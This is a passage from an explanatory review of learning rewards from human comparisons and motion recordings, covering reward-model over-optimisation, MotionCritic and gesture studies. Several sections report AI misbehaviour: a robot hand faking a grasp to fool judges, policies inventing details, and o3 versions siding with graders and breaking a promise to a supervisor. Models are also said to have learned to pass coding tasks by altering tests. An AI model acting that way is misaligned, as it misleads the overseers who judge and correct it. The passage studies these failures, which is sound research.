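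Hopper has only three motors, so it is much easier to control than the humanoids in the motion-capture experiments. A random policy soon makes it hop and tumble, and the judge can start by choosing the clips that look a little closer to a backflip. The judge has far less to choose from when a humanoid begins by collapsing on the floor.

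## Where does learning from judgments go wrong?

The backflip experiment went well partly because the judge kept comparing attempts while Hopper learned. The judge soon saw any new kind of attempt, so the reward model's errors about it didn't last long. Training on comparisons often fails when the policy starts to behave in ways that nobody has judged. It can also fail when the judges are mistaken, can't see what matters or disagree with each other.

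### Behaviour that nobody has judged

Christiano and colleagues trained a policy to play Pong, a video game in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the policy sometimes avoided losing points but didn't score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence indefinitely.

The early clips came from a policy that moved at random, so they presumably contained many missed balls and few winning shots. A reward model can learn from these clips that missing is bad, but little about winning. It may predict people's choices well for these clips but poorly for the behaviour it later leads the policy to adopt.

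*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A language model produces three possible responses to a question. Two of them appear 49 per cent of the time each and have a real quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2 per cent of the time and has a quality of 0.4, but it gets the highest reward because it has a feature that the reward model overrates. The average quality starts at 0.74. A little training raises it, because the reward model ranks the two common responses correctly. With enough training, the language model produces the rare response almost every time, and the average falls to about 0.4. A test of the reward model on ordinary responses would have found it right in nearly every comparison.

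### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring this rise and fall with people would be expensive, because they would have to judge the policy again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from a language model. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each one separately, and scored the results with the gold model.

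They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far the result had moved from the starting model, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models produce the same responses equally often and grows as they become less alike. If d is its square root, the gain in gold score was

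best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The gold score rises, reaches a peak and then falls, although the small model's score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain has gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

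Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the score is the real quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Half of any rise in the score is then real improvement, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the comparisons, where the link between score and quality breaks down. The constant β, which largely reflects this effect, was smaller for larger reward models.

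More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

A common precaution is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. In these experiments it worked like stopping the training early. At any distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score. The penalty can therefore keep a policy from going far past the peak gold score, but it didn't raise that peak. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

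### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used another language model, GPT-4, to judge the results, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N random responses is about σ√(2 log N) better than average. In their model, M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and say nothing about any others. Moving the policy by a KL divergence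 of K is worth about as much as choosing among eᴷ responses. The achievable gain is therefore at most roughly

σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given question. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit.

The formula implies that K should grow only as fast as log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, the policy should move only about 2.3 further in KL divergence. Doubling the achievable gain would require raising the number of relevant comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

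Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, but log M explained 99.0 per cent. The data therefore support steeply diminishing returns more firmly than the exact formula. The pattern was similar when about a third of the labels were wrong. But no people took part, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. They also used the gold scores to find the peak, which a developer who has only the learned reward can't do.

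### Collecting new labels, combining models and auditing

Collecting comparisons throughout training deals with the Pong failure directly, because people get to judge the new behaviour. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that training is split into k rounds of equal distance, with a new reward model for each. The gain in gold score becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak of this curve is k times as far from the starting model as before, and k times as high. The researchers say that the formula must break down beyond some number of rounds. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimisation.

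Collecting new labels takes human time, so researchers have tried to get more out of existing ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes using several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did. Models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores to familiar behaviour and often different scores to unfamiliar behaviour, so a program can discount scores that vary between models. This addresses the same failure as new labels do, but it can't help if all the models make the same mistake.

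Reward models may often favour features that they can't verify. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that each reward model it tested did this, and that policies learned to supply the favoured feature. Policies trained with one reward model invented specific details, while those trained with another deflected. Combining reward models built from different families of language model gave results that were later judged worse than those from taking no precautions.

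Occasional audits worked better. An audit checks a response with a more trusted score and penalises the policy if the response fails. A bad response loses as much on average from a penalty of 1 with a 10 per cent chance of an audit as from a penalty of 10 with a 1 per cent chance. When the average penalty was held fixed, frequent mild penalties improved the judged quality, but rare severe ones hardly changed it. One likely reason is that a policy learns from its own attempts, and most of them never receive a very rare penalty.

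*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) takes another approach to a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. When the policy exploited such a weakness, its internal activity clearly differed from that during normal responses. The paper's method therefore gives the reward model information from inside the policy during training, so that it depends less on surface patterns like apologies.

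### Judges who are fooled or can't see

Human judges can be wrong, an important failure that the gold-model experiments leave out because the gold model is right by definition. In OpenAI's account of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

Collecting more labels doesn't help here. If the judge keeps choosing the clips with the false grasp, each new answer reinforces the reward model's error, and all the models in an ensemble trained on those answers will make the same error. A KL penalty might stop the hand from learning the false grasp, but it might equally stop it from learning to grasp at all.

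The researchers helped the judges by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. But somebody first had to notice that the grasp was false, and the lines don't help with tricks unrelated to depth. OpenAI says the method works only as well as the judge's intuition about which behaviour looks correct.

Judges can't see some qualities, such as torque, in a clip, and they may accidentally encourage wasted effort. The reward model receives the robot's actions as well as its position and speed, so it could learn to reward high torque if the clips people like, such as those of fast running, also tend to involve more torque.

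Torque is easy to penalise because the simulator has the exact value. A designer can add a written penalty like the ones in the first section and leave only the visible qualities to the judges. This works for anything a computer can measure but a viewer can't see. The invented details in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* are harder to penalise, because someone has to check whether they are true.

### A style the policy never tries

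Judges can only compare behaviour that the policy produces. If a simulated walker never swings its arms, judges can't show that they prefer arm-swinging, so the reward model has no examples of that preference to learn from.

The racing game Enduro shows how this slows learning. A policy that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so when a program supplied the labels by comparing game scores, most early clips presumably scored equally badly, and the policy had difficulty learning the game. The human judges avoided this problem by rewarding partial progress, but that works only if some attempts come visibly closer to the goal than others. When the goal is a particular style of dancing, early attempts may all look equally far from it.

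Christiano and colleagues also gave the robots a small bonus for varied actions, partly to help them adjust as the reward model changed. Random variation in the joints produces new movements, but few will amount to a new style. More labels and ensembles don't by themselves produce new behaviour, and a KL penalty makes this failure worse if the starting model rarely or never uses the style people would prefer.

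### Models that side with their grader

Besides finding behaviour that happens to score well, a language model may have learned what graders are and may adapt its behaviour to what it expects them to reward. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model, an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3, reasoned that it should give an even number and replied with 4.

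A single example doesn't show how common this is, and a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. For the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and the company's leaders want double ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. Both kinds of quotation mark work the same way in Python, so a difference between the copies' code indicates whose preference the model follows. The documents had to cover both preferences because, in early tests that covered only one, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

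Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over users, company leaders and an invented European law. Their preferences among users, leaders and the law changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

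They then used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. These are the percentages of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

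The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was given any documents, so most of the difference comes from the belief that the grader wanted honesty.

Training that rewards cheating strengthened the tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred coding style. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by altering the tests. The trained gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

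These experiments are indirect evidence about rewards learned from human comparisons, because they studied automated graders, mostly on short coding tasks, and included only one full training run. But the same problem applies to any judge. As long as the judge rewards what people want, a model that aims to please the judge behaves exactly like one that aims to do what people want. More comparisons of that kind can't distinguish the two models, and neither can an ensemble. With better-informed judges, the two aims conflict less often, but a model that behaves well only to please the judges may still behave differently when it believes nobody is judging.

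### Judges who disagree

Even honest, well-informed judges may want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of them always prefer a brisk walk and 40 per cent always prefer a relaxed one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers gives the brisk walk a reward about 0.4 higher, which is log(0.6/0.4). A policy trained to maximise that reward will always walk briskly if it can, so 40 per cent of people will never get the walk they like. If the groups are equally large, the two walks get the same reward, and something other than the judges' taste determines the style.

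The reward for the brisk walk would also be about 0.4 higher if every judge found the two walks almost equally good and chose the brisk one 60 per cent of the time. In that case, nobody would lose much by getting the brisk walk. The pooled answers look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help unless the program also records who gave each answer.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four reward networks that share some layers, and another network sets the weight of each one for a given clip. With comparisons from 100 people, the average score on six simulated walking and running tasks was 84.3, against 77.4 for a single network of the same design. For the one-legged Hopper, one network seemed to reward a stable gait and another forward progress. The advantage was negligible with 10 judges and large with 100, although the total number of comparisons stayed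 the same.

This makes the reward more robust to disagreement, but it doesn't give each group what it wants. The weights depend on the clip, not the judge, so a brisk walk gets the same score for everybody, and there is still only one policy. Yuan and colleagues also measured success by each task's own score, not by whether the judges liked the result.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate policy for each group of like-minded people. Each person marks a few dozen clips as good or bad. The program starts with several reward models, then alternates between assigning each person to the model that best fits their marks and retraining each model mainly on the marks of the people assigned to it. People who judged different clips can still end up in the same group. The designer chooses the number of groups, which matters for devices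 such as powered leg braces, where every policy may need safety testing.

They tested this on four simulated robots with 30 users, each of whom marked 50 or 100 clips. Dividing the users into three or five groups gave better results than one shared policy, both on average and for the least satisfied 30 per cent. Grouping also did better than training a separate reward model for every user, because one person's marks were too few to train a reliable one. The ranking of the methods mostly held when the researchers altered 16 or 28 per cent of the marks to imitate human error.

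However, the users were programs, each with its own fixed weights for three measured qualities. For two of the robots, one of those qualities was energy efficiency, which a program can calculate but a person watching a clip would find hard to judge. Kim and colleagues plan to try the method with real people and physical robots.

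## What do human judgments add when recorded movement already exists?

Recordings already show natural movement, so a computer may only need to match them. The most direct evidence on whether human judgments add anything comes from *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), for which people judged the naturalness of many thousands of short movements. The movements came from generators, which are networks that train on recordings and then produce new sequences of poses. Unlike the simulated characters in earlier sections, a generated figure has no weight and needs no forces to move.

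### Ten judges and 18,260 questions

The researchers used two generators, MDM and FLAME, to make groups of four 2.5-second movements. Each group came from a single instruction, such as "drink" or "jump", and its movements differed only in the random noise that the generator started from. A judge watched all four together, without seeing the instruction, and chose the most natural one. FLAME's movements were steadier but more alike, so for those the judge chose the worst. The judge could also answer "all good" or "all bad", but these made up only 2.3 per cent of the 18,260 answers in the finished collection, MotionPercept.

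The ten judges were ordinary adults hired through an annotation company. To measure agreement, the researchers gave all ten the same 312 questions. All ten gave the same answer on 82 per cent of them. If they had chosen among the four movements at random, all ten would have agreed on about one question in 262,000. Any two judges agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

People therefore seem to share a standard for natural movement, although some of the agreement probably came from the instructions. The judges had to pass a test before they started, and their guide listed faults to reject, such as stuttering, hands sunk into a leg, and drifting instead of walking. An inspector also checked a tenth of each batch. But the guide only narrowed the standard and didn't fully state it, since one listed fault was simply that the "body pose is unnatural", which a person can apply but a computer can't.

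### Predicting the judges' choices

Each question about MDM's movements gave three comparisons between the best movement and each of the others. The researchers used 46,740 of these comparisons to train a reward model, MotionCritic, with the Bradley–Terry loss, and kept 5,823 for testing. MotionCritic takes the joint rotations and the position of the body in all 60 frames and outputs one score for the whole clip.

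They then checked how often MotionCritic and various older measures matched the judge's choice of movement. Random guessing would match it half the time.

| Measure | MDM | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Contact with the ground | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Distance to a recorded movement (four versions) | 56.8–62.7% | 44.6–59.5% |
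| Feet passing through the floor | 53.6% | 55.6% |

The distances did badly because a recording shows only one way to perform an action. Drinking with the other hand produces a movement that is far from the recording but may look natural. Pose error was a better guide in the *HumanTracker* study, where both robots were meant to follow the same clip.

Each hand-written rule detects one kind of fault, so a rule about ground contact can't detect a twisted arm. Combining four such rules with MotionCritic raised accuracy only from 85.0 to 85.2 per cent on a smaller test, so MotionCritic had apparently learned most of what the rules could contribute.

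MotionCritic was still probably less reliable than a second person would be. Choosing a favourite from a group of four gives three comparisons, and two judges who choose different favourites contradict each other on only one of them. Since judges disagreed about 10 per cent of the time, they contradicted each other on roughly 3 per cent of comparisons, whereas MotionCritic was wrong on 15 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 80.1 per cent when the researchers tested it on judges whose answers were not used in its training.

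How well MotionCritic works on another generator is less certain. *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports its accuracy on the FLAME movements as 67.7 per cent, not the original 81.4. The paper's figures for several of the older measures match the original ones, so the discrepancy seems specific to MotionCritic. If the lower figure is right, the simple rule about ground contact did slightly better than MotionCritic on those movements.

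### Measuring closeness to real movement

Researchers usually evaluate generators by comparing groups of movements. The standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A network first converts each movement into a list of numbers called features. A program then calculates the average and spread of each feature, both for the real movements and for the generated ones. With one feature, the distance is

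(difference between the averages)² + (difference between the spreads)²

If speed were the only feature, the FID would depend only on its average and spread. Real walks that averaged 1.2 metres per second with a spread of 0.3 and generated walks that averaged 1.4 with a spread of 0.2 would have an FID of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With many features, the formula also accounts for how they vary together. A lower FID means the two groups are more alike.

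A low FID doesn't guarantee that any particular movement looks right. The features may not capture a fault such as sliding feet, and a few distorted clips may hardly affect the averages. A low FID also indicates quality only if the recordings themselves are good.

To compare FID with human opinion, the researchers sorted 1,190 real movements from the HumanAct12 collection into five equal groups by MotionCritic's score. Five new volunteers compared movements from different groups, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings followed MotionCritic's scores but not FID, even though MotionCritic had trained only on generated movement. The test put FID at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the best fifth of a collection may differ from typical recordings as much as the worst fifth does.

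More recent work on gestures supports this. In *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026), a system that retrieves gestures from a library scored better than captured human movement on group-wise measures like these, but people didn't rate its gestures as more natural.

### Faults in the recordings

The recordings with the lowest scores turned out to be faulty. A discriminator would have treated them as correct, like the limping steps in the earlier example. MotionCritic could identify the faulty recordings because it had learned from people's choices.

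In another test, viewers compared 120 pairs, each with one HumanAct12 recording and one movement that MDM had generated. They preferred the generated movement in 62.5 per cent of pairs and the recording in 15.8 per cent, and found the rest about equally good. MDM had trained on HumanAct12, so it had evidently not copied all the recordings' faults, possibly because random errors differ from clip to clip and a network that learns what the clips have in common partly smooths out these errors.

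HumanAct12 may be an unusually poor collection. Movements from AMASS, a motion-capture archive, scored higher on average (−1.1, compared with −2.2 for HumanAct12). The lowest-scoring AMASS clips often seemed to defy gravity, mostly because the actor was using an object that the recording left out. For example, a person sitting naturally on a chair looks wrong when the chair is missing.

### Training a generator on the critic's score

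The researchers then used MotionCritic to improve MDM. The model had already trained on HumanAct12 for 350,000 steps, and they added up to 800 more. At each step, they first trained MDM on the recordings as before, then had it generate a movement and adjusted the model to raise the critic's score. A penalty discouraged large changes from one step to the next, though many small changes could still add up.

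They also stopped rewarding scores above 12, roughly the highest score of any HumanAct12 recording. Without this limit, MDM learned to produce very high scores for a few movements, and the average score rose while overall quality fell. The limit reduced this over-optimisation.

These are the results with the limit in place:

| Step | Critic score | FID | Recognisable as the right action | Variety within an action |
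|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% | 2.15 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.14 | 98% | 2.46 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% | 2.63 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% | 2.42 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% | 2.43 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% | 3.04 |

The critic score rose a lot up to step 600, while the other measures changed little. At step 700 the critic score peaked, but FID tripled and a network that recognises actions began to make more mistakes. By step 800 the network failed to recognise about one movement in eight.

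Five volunteers who had not worked on the original collection compared movements from five stages of this training. According to the researchers, their ratings improved throughout. This seems to contradict the last two rows of the table, possibly because the volunteers didn't know which action MDM was supposed to perform. They could have rated a smooth wave highly even if it should have been a throw. There may also be no human ratings for the peak at step 700, since the five stages were apparently 200 steps apart.

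The higher FID is weak evidence of damage, because departing from faulty recordings should also raise it. The drop in recognisable actions is more worrying, although the recognition network could also misclassify good movements that are unlike the recordings. Most likely, the movements still looked natural but matched the instructions less well. The judges were never asked about the instructions, so MotionCritic could not learn that matching them mattered.

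The MotionCritic paper advises against using MotionCritic both to train a generator and to evaluate the result. It also reports that a small change in the movement can change the score sharply, which helps MotionCritic detect subtle faults but makes it harder to use for training.

### Movements that look right but are impossible

Generated movement can also look natural but be impossible for a real body. To measure physical realism, Zhao and colleagues had a simulated body copy each MotionPercept movement as closely as physics allowed, using a tracking reward much like DeepMimic's. The further the copy was from the original, the less physically realistic they considered the original.

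On MDM's movements, MotionCritic's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with physical realism, where 1 would be a perfect match. A hand-written rule about foot contact did better, at 0.44. In one pair, the judges had preferred the figure that was harder to simulate, which floated and slid.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a new model on both the human choices and the physical measurements. Its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with physical realism, and it predicted 85.2 per cent of human choices, as well as MotionCritic did. The two standards are therefore largely compatible, but a model trained on the human choices alone had learned little about physics. This may not matter for a film, where the audience only sees the result, but a robot that copies an impossible movement may fall over.

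### Generators that follow written descriptions

Developers have since used human choices to train larger generators. *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes a model that turns text into movement. Tencent first trained it on more than 3,000 hours of movement, much of it extracted from ordinary videos, and then on 400 hours of carefully selected material. After the first stage, the generated figures often trembled or their feet slid. The second stage greatly reduced these faults.

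In the third stage, people compared pairs of movements generated by the model, and the developers selected 9,228 of the 40,000 pairs that had a clear winner. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable without training a separate reward model. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) describes an experiment with another text-to-motion model in which this method worked better than a reward model when data was scarce. Tencent's developers then added an automatic score for matching the text and written penalties for sliding feet and drifting.

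On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the finished model's quality at 3.43 on average, compared with 3.11 for the best of four older models. The published comparisons don't separate the effect of the human choices from that of the other stages, but they do suggest that selecting good recordings improves quality. A smaller version trained only on the 400 selected hours scored 3.31, slightly above the 3.26 of a same-sized model that first trained on all 3,000 hours. However, the version trained only on the selected hours was worse at following instructions.

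In *MotionRFT*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) used the MotionPercept choices to train a new reward model, which correctly predicted 86.1 per cent of held-out choices. They combined its score with several others, including one for matching the text. The resulting generators followed descriptions better but produced less varied movements for the same description. One generator's variety score fell from 2.27 to 1.64. Viewers preferred an earlier version of the method to the untrained generator, but that version's reward came from matching text, so the result doesn't show what the human choices added.

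The word "preference" can be misleading in this field. *MotionFlux* (2025) describes training on preference pairs, but an automatic text-matching score chose the winners.

### Gestures and expressive style

People may agree less about expression than about sliding feet. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) studied gestures for Pepper, a humanoid robot. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote code to move the robot's joints as the robot spoke 50 short phrases, such as greetings and apologies. In each of five rounds, 50 new people watched videos and rated the gestures from 1 to 5. After each of the first four rounds, the researchers trained the model on pairs of gestures, treating the one with the higher average rating as better. They also added a summary of the ratings and comments to the model's instructions.

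Ratings for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity were significantly higher in the last round than in the first. Expressiveness improved least, by at most 0.32 points for any type of phrase, while relevance rose from 2.00 to 2.78 for encouraging phrases. Lee and colleagues suggest that expressiveness is more abstract and subjective.

The gestures also became less varied. After people complained about unnecessary arm movements, the model almost stopped moving the arms, and it later relied heavily on nodding. The final model used the same four or five gestures for everything when the researchers removed the written feedback from its instructions. This system had no recorded human gestures to imitate, so nothing in its training directly encouraged a natural range of movement.

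A gesture can also look natural without suiting what the speaker is saying. *Reality Check* (2026) reports that many gesture generators produce very natural movement, yet people can hardly tell whether it belongs with the speech they hear or with different speech. In *Semantic Motion Anchors* (2026), 16 people compared a new gesture system with another. They preferred the new one 65 per cent of the time for meaning, but only 53.8 per cent of the time for naturalness, which could easily be chance. Its FID was slightly worse than the other system's. To separate these qualities, *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) has people judge the movement itself in silent clips, and its timing and meaning in clips with sound.

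The MotionPercept judges had no such context. Their guide told them to reject a body that tilted so far it seemed to lose its balance. That is a fault in an ordinary walk but may be right for a drunken one. A critic trained on their choices would probably give even a well-acted drunken walk a low score.

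## How much human input does each method need?

AMP learned a humanoid backflip from a 1.75-second clip, while MotionCritic learned from 18,260 human choices. These figures are a poor measure of how much human input each method needs, because the clip required someone who could do a backflip, whereas the choices required only people who could see which movement looked better.

### Teaching a backflip both ways

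Researchers have taught simulated bodies to backflip both from examples and from human judgments, which makes the backflip a tempting case for comparing the two methods. Peng and colleagues used a clip that contains about 52 poses at 30 poses a second. Their humanoid has 34 degrees of freedom, so the whole example amounts to roughly 1,800 numbers. Christiano and colleagues taught the one-legged Hopper by comparing 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, or less than four seconds per answer.

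The amount of practice also differs. OpenAI reports that Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The AMP policies practised for about 930 to 2,800 hours, depending on the character and task.

These results don't show that the clip saved human time or that the comparisons saved practice. Hopper has a much simpler body, without arms, so it has far fewer ways to do an ugly backflip. Peng and colleagues measured success by closeness to the clip, whereas Christiano and colleagues judged it by watching Hopper. The clip also specified details that Hopper's training did not, such as what the arms do during take-off. And the humanoid started some attempts in mid-air, in poses from the clip, while Hopper had to learn to get into the air by itself. A fair test would teach the same body by both methods and have the same people judge the results.

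### Seconds of recording and thousands of answers

The figures for other behaviours vary just as much:

| What the computer learned | Human input | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid tasks with AMP | From 13.6 seconds (3 clips, 1 actor) to 434 seconds (56 clips, 8 actors) | 100–300 million steps, 30–140 hours on 16 processor cores |
| Simple robot tasks | 700 comparisons for a standard task, 900 for Hopper's backflip | About 70 hours of simulated time for the backflip |
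| An Atari game | 5,500 comparisons, about 5 hours | 50 million steps, about a day on 16 processors and a graphics card |
| Scoring the naturalness of movement (MotionCritic) | 18,260 choices, mostly the best of four | 150 passes through the comparisons |

The amount of recording AMP needs depends largely on how varied the movement has to be. The shortest collection contains only cartwheels, and the longest covers walking, jogging and running. Answering 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each takes between 35 minutes and an hour. DeepMind (2017) reports that 30 minutes of a non-expert's time was sometimes enough in the experiments.

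The MotionCritic figure is large partly because it covers many kinds of action. The questions about MDM's movements involved 52, from drinking to skipping with a rope, so there were only about 340 questions for each. At a guessed ten seconds per question, the whole collection would have taken about 50 hours. The judges only had to convey which versions looked natural, because MDM had already learned to perform the actions from recordings. Making those recordings took additional work.

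### Performers, studios and judges

A clip of a new movement requires a performer, a motion-capture studio and someone to clean up the data and adapt it to the simulated body, unless the clip already exists. Peng and colleagues took some clips from public libraries, where others had already done this work, and added their own recordings and artists' animations. They also reused recordings across tasks, training the humanoid to follow a direction, reach a target and dribble a ball with the same 434-second collection.

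Motion libraries are much less useful for animals and invented creatures, because recordings of them can be scarce. The simulated Tyrannosaurus had only 10.5 seconds of clips. Animating a few seconds of such a creature's movement by hand takes hours of skilled work.

Judging requires people to keep answering while the policy trains, so the five hours for an Atari game may be spread over a day. Contractors worked at uneven rates, so their answers could end up concentrated on a narrow range of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as one reason human answers sometimes worked less well than the same number of synthetic ones.

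"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 in computing. Because these costs were already similar, the paper concludes that there was little to gain from reducing the number of answers much further. At the same hourly price for a computer, training an AMP policy would have cost roughly $30 to $140. A method that saves an hour of labour can easily add more than that hour's wage in computing costs.

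These amounts of labour assume that anyone can start judging after reading a sentence or two. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* describes a process that took more work. The researchers gave the judges a guide and a test, then had an expert recheck about 1,800 of the answers. The judges had to redo any batch in which the expert disagreed with them too often. The researchers also revised the guide during the project, and the judges had to study each new version.

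### Bits and joint angles

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two clips therefore carries at most one bit, or slightly more if the judge can also declare a tie. If 10 per cent of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, each choice carries at most about 0.71 bits, and 900 choices carry at most about 640. Predictable answers carry less information. If the reward model is 90 per cent sure what the judge will choose, and is right about 90 per cent of the time in such cases, the answer adds less than half a bit on average. This is why the program looks for pairs on which its reward models disagree.

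Even 900 bits is only about 110 characters of text. But each perfectly informative answer halves the number of standards the judge could have in mind, so ten such answers can pick out one standard from 1,024. How many answers the program needs depends on how many standards are plausible at the start and whether it can find questions that separate them.

The backflip clip contains far more data, even allowing for the fact that each pose closely resembles the next. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe demonstrations and comparisons with the same formula. The probability that a person chooses movement x is

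exp(β × reward of x) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over all the available movements)

where a larger β means a more reliable choice. For a comparison, two movements are available, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, every possible movement is available. A perfectly reliable demonstrator therefore shows that one movement is at least as good as all the others, which would otherwise take an enormous number of comparisons.

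But the demonstrated movement wins all of these comparisons. A demonstration of a smooth walk doesn't show whether a stiff walk is better than a fall, but one comparison can. Many of the 1,800 numbers in the backflip clip may also be irrelevant to the standard, like the recorded zombie's slow pace, because they reflect the actor's build, habits and timing on that attempt.

A demonstration can even be less informative than a comparison. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which either one can be more informative. A simplified version follows.

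Suppose someone has one of eight styles in mind, which form four pairs of opposites, such as heavy and light. Each style has its own signature movement, which is worth 1 in that style, −1 in the opposite style and 0 in the other six. There are also 100 plain movements that are worth 0 in every style. To demonstrate, the person chooses one of the 108 movements. In a comparison, the person chooses between the signature movements of two opposite styles. The formula then gives the average information in each answer, in bits:

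| Person | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable (β = 10) | 2.98 | 0.25 |
| Unreliable (β = 1) | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The reliable person almost always demonstrates the right movement, which identifies the style and provides nearly all of the three bits needed. A comparison provides only a quarter of a bit, because three times out of four it's about the wrong pair of styles. The unreliable person demonstrates the right movement only about 2.5 per cent of the time, because there are so many plain movements to choose instead, but still answers correctly 88 per cent of the time when the comparison is about the right pair.

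Here each person is equally reliable at demonstrating and comparing. Someone who can recognise a good backflip but can't do one is much less reliable at demonstrating than at comparing, which favours comparisons further.

### Equal numbers of each kind of feedback

For *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues compared the methods under more controlled conditions. They used ten simulated tasks, including walking, running and driving, and generated six kinds of feedback for each:

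- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections, which replace an attempt with a better one
- descriptions, which give a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

Each reward model was trained on 10,000 pieces of one kind of feedback, and a policy was then trained on its reward. For demonstrations, the reward model was trained on comparisons in which each demonstration was preferred to random behaviour.

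Comparisons had no general advantage, since at least one other kind of human input matched or beat them across the tasks. The two kinds of description usually worked best, but demonstrations were best for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Rewards learned from demonstrations often differed considerably from the task's real reward, yet in the humanoid task they still produced policies close to the expert's level. Evidently, a reward can be inaccurate for many movements and still lead a policy to a good one.

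The researchers also added errors to the feedback, which made the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons noticeably less accurate. The errors had less effect on rewards learned from descriptions and demonstrations, although those from demonstrations had been less accurate to begin with.

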